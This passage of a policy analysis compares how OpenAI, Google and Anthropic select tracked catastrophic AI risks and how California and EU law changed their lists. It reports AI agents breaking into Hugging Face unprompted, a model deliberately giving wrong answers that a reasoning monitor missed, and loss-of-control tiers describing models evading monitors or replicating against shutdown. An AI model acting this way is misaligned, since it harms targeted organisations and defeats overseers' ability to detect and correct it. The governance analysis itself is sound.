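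| Measurable | Not met: tests detect changed opinions, not the potential for severe harm | Met: testers can see whether a model breaks in | Not met: a full test needs classified information | Disputed: tests cover the early steps but not survival on the open internet |
| Severe | Disputed: a bank run could reach the bar, but OpenAI implies that persuasion doesn't | Met: attacks on infrastructure could reach the bar, though none has yet | Met: one nuclear weapon can kill over 100,000 people | Disputed: it depends on whether the copies may also hack |
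| Net new | Met: nobody could hold millions of skilled conversations cheaply in 2021 | Met: a small gang could not attack hundreds of hospitals a month | Met: no small group could build a nuclear weapon | Met: computer worms could spread, but not earn money and adapt |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Disputed: a bank run is fast, but most manipulation works slowly | Met: a hospital feels the loss of its computers at once | Met: the deaths are immediate and permanent | Met: nobody could recall copies that had learned to survive |
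| OpenAI's decision | Removed | Tracked Category | Research Category | Research Category |

Cyber offence is the only one of the four that passes every test, and the only one OpenAI tracks. OpenAI's main argument for not tracking nuclear risk is that it is hard to measure, because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Radiological risk would stay untracked even if governments published everything they know about nuclear weapons, because a dirty bomb would probably fall short of severe harm and a determined group could have built one in 2021.

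The decision on replication depends on the threat model, which OpenAI considers immature. This immaturity affects both the plausibility and severity criteria in the checklist, because each requires a route to severe harm.

### What persuasion fails

Persuasion's exclusion is harder to explain because the evidence points to three criteria. OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm, which suggests that persuasion does not meet the severity criterion. But a risk needs only one plausible threat model to count as severe, and in 2023 OpenAI described the most persuasive models as potential weapons for controlling states.

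OpenAI's later statements suggest that it has trouble measuring the risk from persuasion. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of four risk areas, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the fourth, harmful manipulation. It also thinks monitoring after release is a better way to address many of these risks than testing before release. This could explain why OpenAI doesn't track persuasion, but not why it removed the category altogether while keeping nuclear risk, which is also hard to measure, as a Research Category.

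The requirement for instantaneous or irremediable harm, which Mowshowitz singled out, best explains the removal, because a risk that doesn't meet it would stay off the list even if tests improved. The requirement also fits the list's purpose. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the five criteria as marking the risks the company most needs to prepare for in advance, and preparation matters less when people can see a harm developing and repair it afterwards.

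Google describes manipulation as a slower harm that society can defend itself against. Under OpenAI's checklist, both traits count against tracking the risk at all, whereas Google uses them only to decide how much security to recommend. The companies could therefore agree on every fact about manipulation and still publish different lists of tracked risks.

Google's facts only loosely match OpenAI's criterion, however. OpenAI asks how quickly people feel a harm "once realized", whereas Google describes how quickly a whole scenario unfolds. A campaign might take a year to persuade savers that their banks are unsafe, and the run might then take two days. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023. Google could reasonably call the year-long campaign slow, but OpenAI would count its harm as instantaneous.

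Defending against a harm is also different from repairing it. Warning people about manipulative chatbots may prevent a bank run, but it doesn't restore a bank that has already failed.

A manipulated election is harder to classify. The result takes effect on one day, but most of the damage would come from what the winner did over the following years, and courts or voters might be able to reverse the result. OpenAI's criterion probably excludes this case and most others that people worry about, such as a gradual loss of trust in public institutions. It excludes persuasion entirely only if OpenAI also rejects every fast scenario, perhaps because it finds them too unlikely, too small or impossible to measure. OpenAI hasn't said whether it considered any fast scenarios.

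### Whether OpenAI applies its criteria consistently

OpenAI's criterion requires harm to be instantaneous *or* irremediable, so a cyber attack can qualify on speed alone. A hospital that loses its computers is in trouble within minutes, even if it recovers within a month. Google expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage from a stolen hacking model, much as it expects social defences to limit manipulation. But it doesn't describe cyber harm as slow, so even on Google's account, OpenAI's criterion can exclude manipulation and keep cyber offence.

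OpenAI's remark that persuasion needs solutions at a societal level is harder to reconcile with the rest of its list. When a model reaches High for cyber offence, OpenAI plans to contribute to better cyberdefence policies as well as add its own safeguards. When one reaches Critical for biology, it plans to contribute to pandemic preparedness. OpenAI sets a threshold in both areas and treats society's response as an addition to it, and nothing in the five criteria explains why persuasion should be different.

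OpenAI's rules do give nuclear risk a lower status than cyber attack. This is odd, because nuclear risk has the worst single outcome of the four risks, while the costliest cyber attacks have done about $10 billion of damage. But OpenAI's checklist doesn't let greater severity make up for lower measurability, so a nuclear weapon a hundred times more destructive would still be a Research Category.

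OpenAI applies its measurability requirement less strictly to chemical weapons, which it tracks based on biological tests. It could have kept nuclear weapons in the same category on the same basis. Biological tests are probably a better indicator of a model's ability in chemistry than in nuclear engineering, so there is a reasonable case for separating the two. But the requirement is much easier to meet when OpenAI defines a category broadly enough to include something it can measure.

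AI self-improvement fits the criteria least well, although OpenAI tracks it. In the column that should describe a severe harm, OpenAI writes for the High threshold that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate and that safety work needs to be well advanced by then. For Critical, it worries that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than its oversight can deal with them. Both dangers are indirect, so self-improvement fits fairly well into Research Categories, which OpenAI reserves partly for capabilities that "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine the safeguards against tracked risks.

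The threat model for replication is in some ways more specific, since researchers have already tested its early steps. Better measurement might justify the difference in status, because OpenAI can observe its own research directly. But one of OpenAI's two tests for Critical, a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months, can be confirmed only afterward. Mowshowitz calculates that at least three generations of models would pass before OpenAI knew it had crossed the threshold. The other test, a superhuman research agent, should give earlier warning.

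OpenAI's best argument for tracking runaway self-improvement is that it could be impossible to reverse and could make every other risk worse. This is a good argument, but it depends on a judgement about how dangerous a risk might be when its threat model is incomplete, and a similar judgement could have kept replication on the list.

### What Google's and Anthropic's rules predict

Google's and Anthropic's rules are looser than OpenAI's, so they are harder to contradict. The table compares what each rule suggests with what each company did.

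| Risk | Google's rule | Google's list | Anthropic's rule | Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Permits either answer | Exploratory CCL | Suggests no row | No row |
| Cyber offence | Suggests a CCL | CCL | Permits either answer, but increasingly suggests a row | No row |
| Nuclear and radiological | Permits either answer | Part of the combined CBRN levels | Suggests no row for small groups; unclear for states | No row |
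| Autonomous replication | Permits either answer | No level of its own | Permits either answer | No row of its own |

Google's rule gives a clear result only for cyber offence, where the routes to severe harm are well known and the evidence is strong. For the other risks, the result depends on how likely Google thinks severe harm is compared with other domains, and Google publishes no such ranking. Google had a threshold for replication in 2024 but not in 2025, and its present rule could justify either list.

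The strength of society's defences doesn't affect Google's final security recommendations. Google considers defences against some CBRN threats hard to build and defences against manipulation viable, but it recommends Security Level 2+ for both risks.

Anthropic's rule matches its list better on persuasion and nuclear weapons. Persuasion should rank low because its harm is slow enough to give warning, and no AI persuasion campaign has come close to causing a catastrophe. Anthropic also requires AI to have a clear role in creating a risk, which counts against including nuclear weapons, at least for small groups that can't get the nuclear material.

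For cyber offence, the answer depends on probabilities that Anthropic doesn't publish. Suppose the earlier example of 10,000 expected deaths (a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten million) is the yearly risk from a biological weapon. At $10 million a life, close to the values US regulators use, that is $100 billion of expected damage a year. A cyber attack that did $500 billion of damage would need a 1 in 5 chance each year to match it. At 1 in 100, its expected damage would be only $5 billion a year. These odds and losses are invented, but they show how Anthropic could rank even a very damaging cyber attack well below biological weapons.

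Anthropic's low ranking of cyber offence is less convincing because its proposal for regulating AI developers includes offensive cyber operations among its priority risks. The company might answer that its scaling policy sets a higher bar than a law should, but it hasn't published a comparison showing where cyber offence falls short of it.

### Changing the severity figure and the baseline

Two of OpenAI's criteria depend on numbers that it could have set differently. The compliance document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for damage.

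Moving the baseline for the net-new test from 2021 to the end of 2025 would let older AI models count as existing tools. In the table, only one number changes at a time, and the other criteria stay the same.

| Risk | Severe harm starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion | Baseline moves to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Clearly severe, but still not measurable | No longer clearly net new |
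| Cyber offence | No change | Still net new |
| Nuclear and radiological | A dirty bomb could now be severe, but still not net new | No change |
| Autonomous replication | Much easier to call severe | Still net new |

The lower severity figure would matter most for replication. In the earlier example of escaped copies that each make $1,000 a day from fraud, about 2,700 copies would reach the lower figure in a year, compared with 550,000 for the higher one. Renting 2,700 high-end chips under false names is still difficult, but far easier to imagine. Replication would then have a specific route to severe harm that doesn't involve hacking or weapons, and OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the threat models are immature. It could still object that nobody can measure whether the copies would survive, or that a year of separate frauds isn't a single incident.

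Persuasion would also meet the lower threshold. A chatbot that talked 100,000 people into losing $10,000 each would do $1 billion of damage. But OpenAI still couldn't measure how close a model was to doing this, and it might regard the losses as gradual and repayable. So the severity figure alone can't explain why persuasion is missing from its list.

A lower figure would also require OpenAI to give smaller disasters some of the attention it now reserves for much larger ones. The NotPetya cyber attack, for example, would exceed that figure about ten times over.

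The later baseline changes the result only for persuasion, which becomes less likely to qualify. By the end of 2025, researchers had measured large changes in opinion after conversations with widely available models. A slightly more persuasive model would add to an existing ability rather than create a new one. In cyber offence, OpenAI didn't release a model rated High until February 2026, so the ability to remove attackers' main bottlenecks was still new. Google's baseline is close to OpenAI's, so baselines don't explain why the two companies disagree about manipulation.

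The baseline affects when a model reaches a threshold more than whether a category is tracked. OpenAI measures self-improvement against its researchers' work in 2024, and Mowshowitz pointed out in April 2025 that its models would already have been very close to High if the baseline had been 2021. Self-improvement would have been a Tracked Category either way, but the tighter security that High requires would have started sooner.

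### Published tests of the criteria

Mowshowitz's commentary comes closest to a full test of the persuasion decision. He also prompted OpenAI's o3 model to assess the company's reasoning. The output was that the argument is logically coherent but "strategically unconvincing", and that persuasion should be restored at least as a Research Category. A model's output depends heavily on how the question is asked, so this adds little to his own analysis.

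In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. They found that most companies give no reasons for the risks they leave out. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. The study predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework. Stelling and colleagues credited OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria for choosing which risks to track, but objected that neither company explains why the excluded risks don't meet those criteria.

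Meta's case shows how much judgement such a checklist leaves to the company using it. Its criteria are nearly the same as OpenAI's, yet its list had no entry for automated AI research, which OpenAI tracks. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, gives a clearer reason for leaving out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replication. It considers studies of their likelihood methodologically immature. OpenAI makes a similar argument about replication but still kept that risk as a Research Category.

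*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares OpenAI's list with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI, and finds that OpenAI gives priority to testing for only three. This doesn't show that the criteria are wrong, because the repository includes harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, which usually fall far below OpenAI's bar. The study also concludes that the framework doesn't strictly require tests for any risk, since the chief executive can decide whether they happen. If that is right, even a risk that meets all five criteria might not be tested for.

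OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied publicly to any of these analyses.

### How much the criteria explain

The criteria explain fairly well why OpenAI and Google split over nuclear weapons. OpenAI wants a workable test before it tracks a risk, while Google can list a domain based on early research. The criteria also explain most of the split over persuasion, provided that OpenAI sees no fast, severe persuasion scenario that it could measure.

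The stated criteria don't explain why OpenAI left persuasion out of even its Research Categories, or why it ranks self-improvement above replication. Anthropic has no row for cyber offence, but its rule would also have allowed one.

OpenAI could have chosen criteria to suit a list it already wanted, so a good match between its criteria and its list is weak evidence about its reasons. Meta had already published the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, so OpenAI didn't invent it to remove persuasion, though it did choose to adopt it.

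A risk that emerged after April 2025 would be a fairer test. The weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the US government in 2026 may provide one. A model that could break the encryption behind bank payments could cause severe and immediate harm, no comparable tool existed in 2021, and experts could check whether its attack worked. Under OpenAI's criteria, its rewritten framework should probably track this ability, either within cybersecurity or as a separate category.

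## How California and EU law changed what developers list

OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep two lists of severe risks, one in a voluntary framework and one in a compliance document for regulators. Each company writes both of its lists about the same models, so different beliefs about the technology can't explain why the lists differ. Either a law caused the difference, or the two documents define serious harm differently.

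### The EU's four fixed risks

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The Act leaves most of the detail open, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the safety part of a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

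The experts who led the drafting of the Code describe it in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories must adopt a safety framework and, as the law firm BCLP explains in BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, give the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. They must always assess four specified risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for companies, defines them in words taken largely from the Code:

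- **CBRN:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making them much easier for malicious people or much more damaging.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, with self-replication among the possible causes.
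- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, whether the target is much of the public or a few people who make very important decisions.

A signatory must also look for systemic risks beyond the four the Code specifies. METR suggests choosing among these partly by how fast the harm arrives and whether anyone can remedy it. A similar criterion best explains why OpenAI dropped persuasion. But the four specified risks are mandatory regardless of speed or remedy, so a signatory can't leave out manipulation by arguing that its harm is slow and reparable.

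The Code also sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. It covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so a manipulated election can count even if nobody dies and no property is lost.

Besides naming the four risks, signatories must define measurable tiers of capability for each one, including at least one that their models have not reached. They also commit to testing models for each risk and estimating its likelihood and severity, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe how to define the tiers. A company could therefore meet this requirement by setting a manipulation tier so high that no model would reach it for years.

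### California's narrower list

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

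The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- by carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
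- by evading the control of its developer or user.

California's law doesn't list manipulation, though a model that swindled people out of $1 billion by itself might count as theft. Its cyber clause is also narrower than the EU's. On a plain reading, the clause doesn't cover a gang that closely supervises a model while using it to attack hundreds of hospitals, a danger much like the one OpenAI's High threshold addresses. The clause fits the Hugging Face breach better, since nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack the company, but nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion.

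New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 named CBRN weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so it probably adds no new domain. The White House accord of September 2026 came too late to explain the lists compared here, the newest of which dates from July 2026. It is also voluntary, and Reuters describes commitments to form safety teams and hire outside auditors, but no list of risks.

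### OpenAI's second list

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It serves as both the framework California requires and a public summary of the one the EU Code requires. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

The definitions follow the laws closely. OpenAI's entry for cyber offence repeats most of the EU's wording, and its entry for loss of control joins the EU's definition to California's list of crimes. Its entry for manipulation starts with the EU's phrase about strategic distortion but mentions only behaviour and leaves out beliefs, and all its examples are campaigns aimed at the public, such as election interference. A chatbot that deceived one finance minister into closing a sound bank would clearly fit the EU's definition, but less clearly OpenAI's.

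**Cyber offence** has three tiers. Tier 1 covers models that match public resources or give material help with known attack methods. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word.

**CBRN** also has three tiers, but the upper two describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says it "principally" builds safeguards against those two and repeats its argument that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. It promises to do more research on nuclear and radiological threats and work more with national security officials, which is roughly what a Research Category already involves.

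OpenAI describes no tier for **harmful manipulation** that a reader could apply, though it writes that "this risk tier" is subject to further research and may change substantially. Google uses nearly the same words in a note on its own manipulation threshold, but it does state the threshold. OpenAI prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The AI Office seems to want both. In July 2026 it discussed with signatories how information from real-world use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

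This entry appears to fall short of the Code, which requires a measurable tier for manipulation. The public document is only a summary, so the full version might contain such a tier. But OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, so a finished tier seems unlikely.

**Loss of control** is the one domain where OpenAI's compliance document goes further than its voluntary framework. The document sets three tiers based on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive. A Tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra seems to meet at least part of that description, since such a monitor missed most of its deliberately wrong answers in OpenAI's tests. The Preparedness Framework puts this ability in a Research Category without a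 threshold.

Replication also returns in a small way in OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers. One example for Tier 3, the highest, is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". A model that kept copying itself onto new servers while people tried to shut it down would fit that quite well. OpenAI warns that these tiers are exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

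Reaching a tier in this document has less definite consequences than reaching High or Critical. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it doesn't specify which safeguards each tier requires.

### A lower bar for harm, with the same alarms

OpenAI's compliance document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the one in its voluntary framework. The figures come from California's law, but OpenAI leaves out serious injuries. Anthropic had also set a much higher threshold voluntarily. Its first policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe.

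California's law widened OpenAI's definition of a serious cyber risk to include smaller disasters, which a less capable model can usually cause. But OpenAI kept the same descriptions for its upper cyber tiers, so the change did not give the company an earlier point at which to act. The NotPetya attack, for example, did far more damage than California's definition requires, but it spread largely through techniques that were already public. A model that helped someone repeat it might therefore be no higher than Tier 1.

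The lower figures help reconcile OpenAI's two answers on persuasion. OpenAI could believe that manipulation might easily do $1 billion of damage but not hundreds of billions, and that nobody can yet measure how close a model is to causing either amount. Those beliefs would give it good reason to leave persuasion off the voluntary list and to name it for regulators without setting a tier, as it did.

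### Anthropic's two lists, six days apart

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply. Its announcement named three risk areas that closely match the California law: cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. It did not name manipulation, which only the EU lists.

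Anthropic's rewritten voluntary scaling policy took effect on 24 February 2026 with no entry for cyber, nuclear weapons or persuasion. On 2 March, the company updated its compliance document. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reproduces that document's change log, which lists revised tiers in "all four systemic risk categories" and new "nascent" tiers for harmful manipulation, which the voluntary policy did not cover.

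The table compares the two companies' voluntary and compliance documents as they now stand.

| Risk | OpenAI, voluntary | OpenAI, compliance | Anthropic, voluntary | Anthropic, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion or manipulation | Absent | Named; no tier described | No row | "Nascent" tiers since March 2026 |
| Cyber offence | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers | No row | Tiers |
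| Nuclear and radiological | Research Category | Named; upper tiers cover only biological and chemical threats | No row | Named as part of CBRN |
| Autonomous replication | Research Category | Close to an example in the top loss-of-control tier | No row of its own | No category of its own; nearest is sabotage and loss of control |

Nuclear risk gives the clearest evidence that the law made a difference. Anthropic covers nuclear weapons in the document it writes for regulators but not in its scaling policy, probably because California and the EU name them, so it can't easily drop them from the regulatory document. Anthropic might leave cyber attacks and manipulation out of its scaling policy because it reserves that policy for larger catastrophes than California's law covers, but a single nuclear weapon could easily exceed either standard. Its argument that attackers lack the material applies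 equally to both documents, so that can't explain the difference either.

Anthropic may have done what OpenAI did and named nuclear risk without giving it a threshold. The only weapons threshold in the change log is the one Anthropic revised in June 2026, for making new chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic probably added manipulation to its compliance document because of the EU. California's law doesn't require it, and the update came five months before the AI Office could start issuing fines. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the post that explained the February rewrite, lists the EU Code among the requirements that the compliance document addresses. The change log doesn't explain the new tiers, so this is an inference from the dates. If it is right, the Code led Anthropic to write thresholds for a capability it had called, a year earlier, too poorly understood to include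 in its commitments.

In automated research, which both documents cover, Anthropic's scaling policy influenced its compliance document instead. Anthropic revised the policy on 8 July 2026, then changed the matching tier in the compliance document on 24 July to align with it. The laws seem to add domains that a company would otherwise leave out, while the company still shapes the thresholds it cares about most.

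Anthropic's (2026) proposal for regulating AI developers lists a different set of risks, limited to harms that the company considers severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. It recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's but leaves out nuclear weapons, which California includes, and manipulation, which the EU includes. This suggests that Anthropic covers those two risks to satisfy regulators but is not convinced that a law needs to cover them.

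### Google's single document

Google appears to use its Frontier Safety Framework for both purposes. Zhu collected all the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks that could be found, along with related documents. The collection includes compliance documents from OpenAI and Anthropic but none from Google.

Google doesn't say which laws its framework is meant to comply with, but much of the wording matches the EU's. Google describes "post-market monitoring" and a "risk acceptance determination", and promises a review if it has reason to think the framework's adequacy has been "materially undermined". One security measure, "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", also appears almost word for word in OpenAI's compliance document. Google's four domains also match the EU's four risks, if its combined domain for AI research and misalignment counts as loss of control.

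The voluntary lists may differ on persuasion partly because of how many documents each company keeps. OpenAI and Anthropic could satisfy the Code by naming manipulation in a second document and leaving their voluntary lists unchanged, while Google had only one public list to put it in. All three companies now name manipulation for regulators, but they still disagree about the threshold. Google has an exploratory one, Anthropic has nascent tiers, and OpenAI describes none.

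In April 2026 Google added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, but it was probably not adapting its thresholds to the figures in California's law. A company doing that would surely have included cyber attack, where damage of $1 billion has already happened, and Google set no lower tier for it. The law might still have influenced Google's decision, since the timing and the lower bar both fit.

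### Whether the Code explains Google's manipulation threshold

Google added the threshold on 22 September 2025, 74 days after the Commission released the Code and 51 days after the duties began. It presented the threshold as an application of its earlier research on manipulation, not as a response to a law.

The Code explains the timing of Google's manipulation threshold better than the company's earlier research does. Google DeepMind's paper on the harms of persuasive AI, by El-Sayed and colleagues, appeared in April 2024, a month before the company's first framework. Google then published two versions of the framework without a manipulation threshold, so the research alone can't explain why the third included one. Google and the Code also both call the domain "harmful manipulation".

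Drafts of the Code had included manipulation since November 2024, but Google left it out of version 2.0 of its framework the following February. Google may have been waiting for the final text, since a draft creates no duties. OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary list in April 2025, when the latest draft still listed manipulation, so the prospect of a European rule was not enough to keep it there.

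Google was not the only developer to change its framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several developers updated theirs in 2025, with additions that included harmful manipulation. A shared legal deadline could explain the timing, but so could companies copying one another.

The Code better explains when Google set its threshold than what the threshold covers. Google's definition covers only people who interact with the model in contexts that Google has identified, while the EU's would also cover mass-produced propaganda. Google has also done far more than its rivals seem to have considered necessary under the same Code. It has run large experiments on real people and reports on manipulation at length, whereas OpenAI's section on the subject is a single paragraph.

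Google most likely added manipulation to its list in September 2025 because of the Code. The earlier research enabled it to write a threshold and test models against it. Google might eventually have added manipulation without the Code, but nothing in its first two frameworks suggests that it was in a hurry to do so.

### Risks a company can still drop quietly

Both laws regulate changes to a framework. According to Zhu, a developer in California that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, while EU signatories must send each update and a change log to the AI Office within five business days. When Anthropic announced its compliance document, it praised the California law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

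Those duties apply to the document that a company designates for compliance, which at OpenAI and Anthropic is separate from the voluntary framework with the better-known list. About two months after praising the law, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep a list of capabilities under study, and with it the promise to keep looking for new candidates. Cyber operations had been the only entry on that list, and Anthropic's compliance document still covered cyber offence. Zhu found no mention of the dropped commitment in Anthropic's account of the rewrite.

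Such omissions are common. Zhu compared successive versions of frameworks from six companies that publish some account of their changes, and found 392 material changes. The companies' accounts omitted 30% of them and mentioned another 34% only vaguely, such as by referring generally to the part of the policy that had changed. Zhu did the coding with help from AI models, and no other person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

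The combined share was slightly higher for revisions made after California's law took effect (67%) than for earlier ones (60%). This is weak evidence against the law having lowered the share, because there were only eight revisions, and one of the later ones was Anthropic's rewrite of its voluntary policy. Google's April 2026 update to a document that apparently does serve as its legal framework had the lowest share of the eight, at 48%.

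Penalties for breaking a published commitment could also encourage companies to promise less. A precise manipulation threshold gives regulators much more to enforce than OpenAI's paragraph does. The EU Code limits this incentive by requiring measurable tiers, but only if the AI Office insists on them.

If OpenAI removed nuclear risk from the Research Categories in its current rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, neither law would clearly require it to explain why, because its compliance document would still name the risk. If it removed manipulation from the compliance document, however, it would have to publish a justification within 30 days and would no longer cover a risk that the EU Code requires it to assess.

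## Other explanations, from competition to earlier commitments

Legal duties can't explain the whole pattern. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary list before California passed its law, and Anthropic shortened its own list after that law took effect. Critics of both companies usually blame competition. Other possible causes are a lack of expertise, a decision to leave some risks to other people, the burden of making promises, and copying other developers.

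### Commercial pressure

A company that wants to release models quickly has a reason to drop any risk whose threshold its models are about to reach. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn in April 2025 that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. If he is right, we should expect risks to disappear from a list as models approach their thresholds, and risks with distant thresholds to stay.

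| Decision | How close the models were | What the company did | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, OpenAI, April 2025 | Rated Medium, the level directly below High | Removed it | Partly |
| Biology, OpenAI, April 2025 | Approaching High two months later | Kept it | No |
| Nuclear, OpenAI, April 2025 | No public sign that they were close | Demoted it | No |
| Replication, OpenAI, April 2025 | Probably not close | Demoted it | No |
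| Cyber, Google, November 2025 | At the alert threshold | Kept it | No |
| Cyber, Anthropic, February 2026 | Strong, but Anthropic had set no threshold | Stopped listing it for study | Yes |
| Cyber, OpenAI, 2026 | High in February, Critical by September | Kept it | No |

Biology isn't one of the four disputed risks, but it is a good comparison because OpenAI reviewed it in the same rewrite as persuasion. OpenAI wrote then that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would soon create a meaningful risk of severe harm. By June 2025, it was preparing extra safeguards because its models were nearing the High threshold for biology. If OpenAI had used the rewrite to remove obstacles to its own work, it would have started with biology.

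The persuasion rating had barely constrained OpenAI. In April 2025 the company removed the labels "low" and "medium" from its whole framework because, according to the change log, those levels played no part in how it carried out the work. Only the prospect of a High rating could have given it a commercial motive to stop tracking persuasion. A High rating might have been unwelcome because persuasion is hard to separate from ordinary use. OpenAI can train a model to refuse to write exploits and still sell it to programmers, but a model that refused to write persuasively would be much less useful for adverts, job applications and fundraising letters. This motive is plausible, though nobody has produced evidence that it influenced the decision.

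OpenAI kept its cyber category even though it was costing the company money. In August 2026, OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI says the monitoring system may sometimes stop customers' legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

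This is good but limited evidence against the simplest commercial explanation. OpenAI could hardly have stopped tracking cyber risks a few weeks after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. The delay to Astra was also short, and a threshold that blocked a flagship model for a year would be a much harder test.

Anthropic's treatment of cyber fits the commercial explanation best. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the policy no longer covers cyber operations and raises the possibility that Anthropic removed them because its models would pass every test. The main difficulty with the commercial explanation is that Anthropic loosened its duties in the same rewrite, so a cyber row would have committed it to little more than analysing the threat in each Risk Report. Anthropic also kept its row for known chemical and biological weapons, which comes with protections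 it was already paying for.

Mowshowitz instead thinks Anthropic stopped checking its models for autonomy because it now assumes they have it. That is reasonable if the company also keeps up the extra testing and faster work on safeguards that its old checkpoint would have required.

Google is the hardest company to fit into this account. It added a threshold for models' ability to change people's behaviour, even though it makes most of its money from advertising and so had an obvious commercial reason to avoid one.

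### What the companies may do when rivals do less

Each company has written competition into its framework openly, in clauses that let it take account of less careful rivals.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | Another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm it | A rival's public model is as capable and less well guarded | Nothing, since Anthropic doesn't commit to its industry-wide recommendations |
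| What the company may do | Lower its safeguards in that area | Conclude that its own release adds little risk | Go ahead despite a high level of risk across the industry |
| Main conditions | Overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise; OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and shares information to support that claim | Google's own judgement of the remaining risk | If the comparison with rivals plays a major role, Anthropic explains it, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve |

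OpenAI's clause drew the most criticism when it appeared. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk non-profit, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI also uses the phrase "race to the bottom" to justify its condition that it stay more protective than the rival. The condition limits how far standards can fall in one step. But if a second company had the same clause and a third had no safeguards at all, OpenAI and the second company could both lower their standards most of the way to the third's level and still meet the condition.

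Anthropic's policy included an exception from the start, and it widened over time. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent. The 2024 version required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic no longer needs an exception because it starts from a lower level of protection, and it promises more if it has a clear lead or if its competitors are also being careful.

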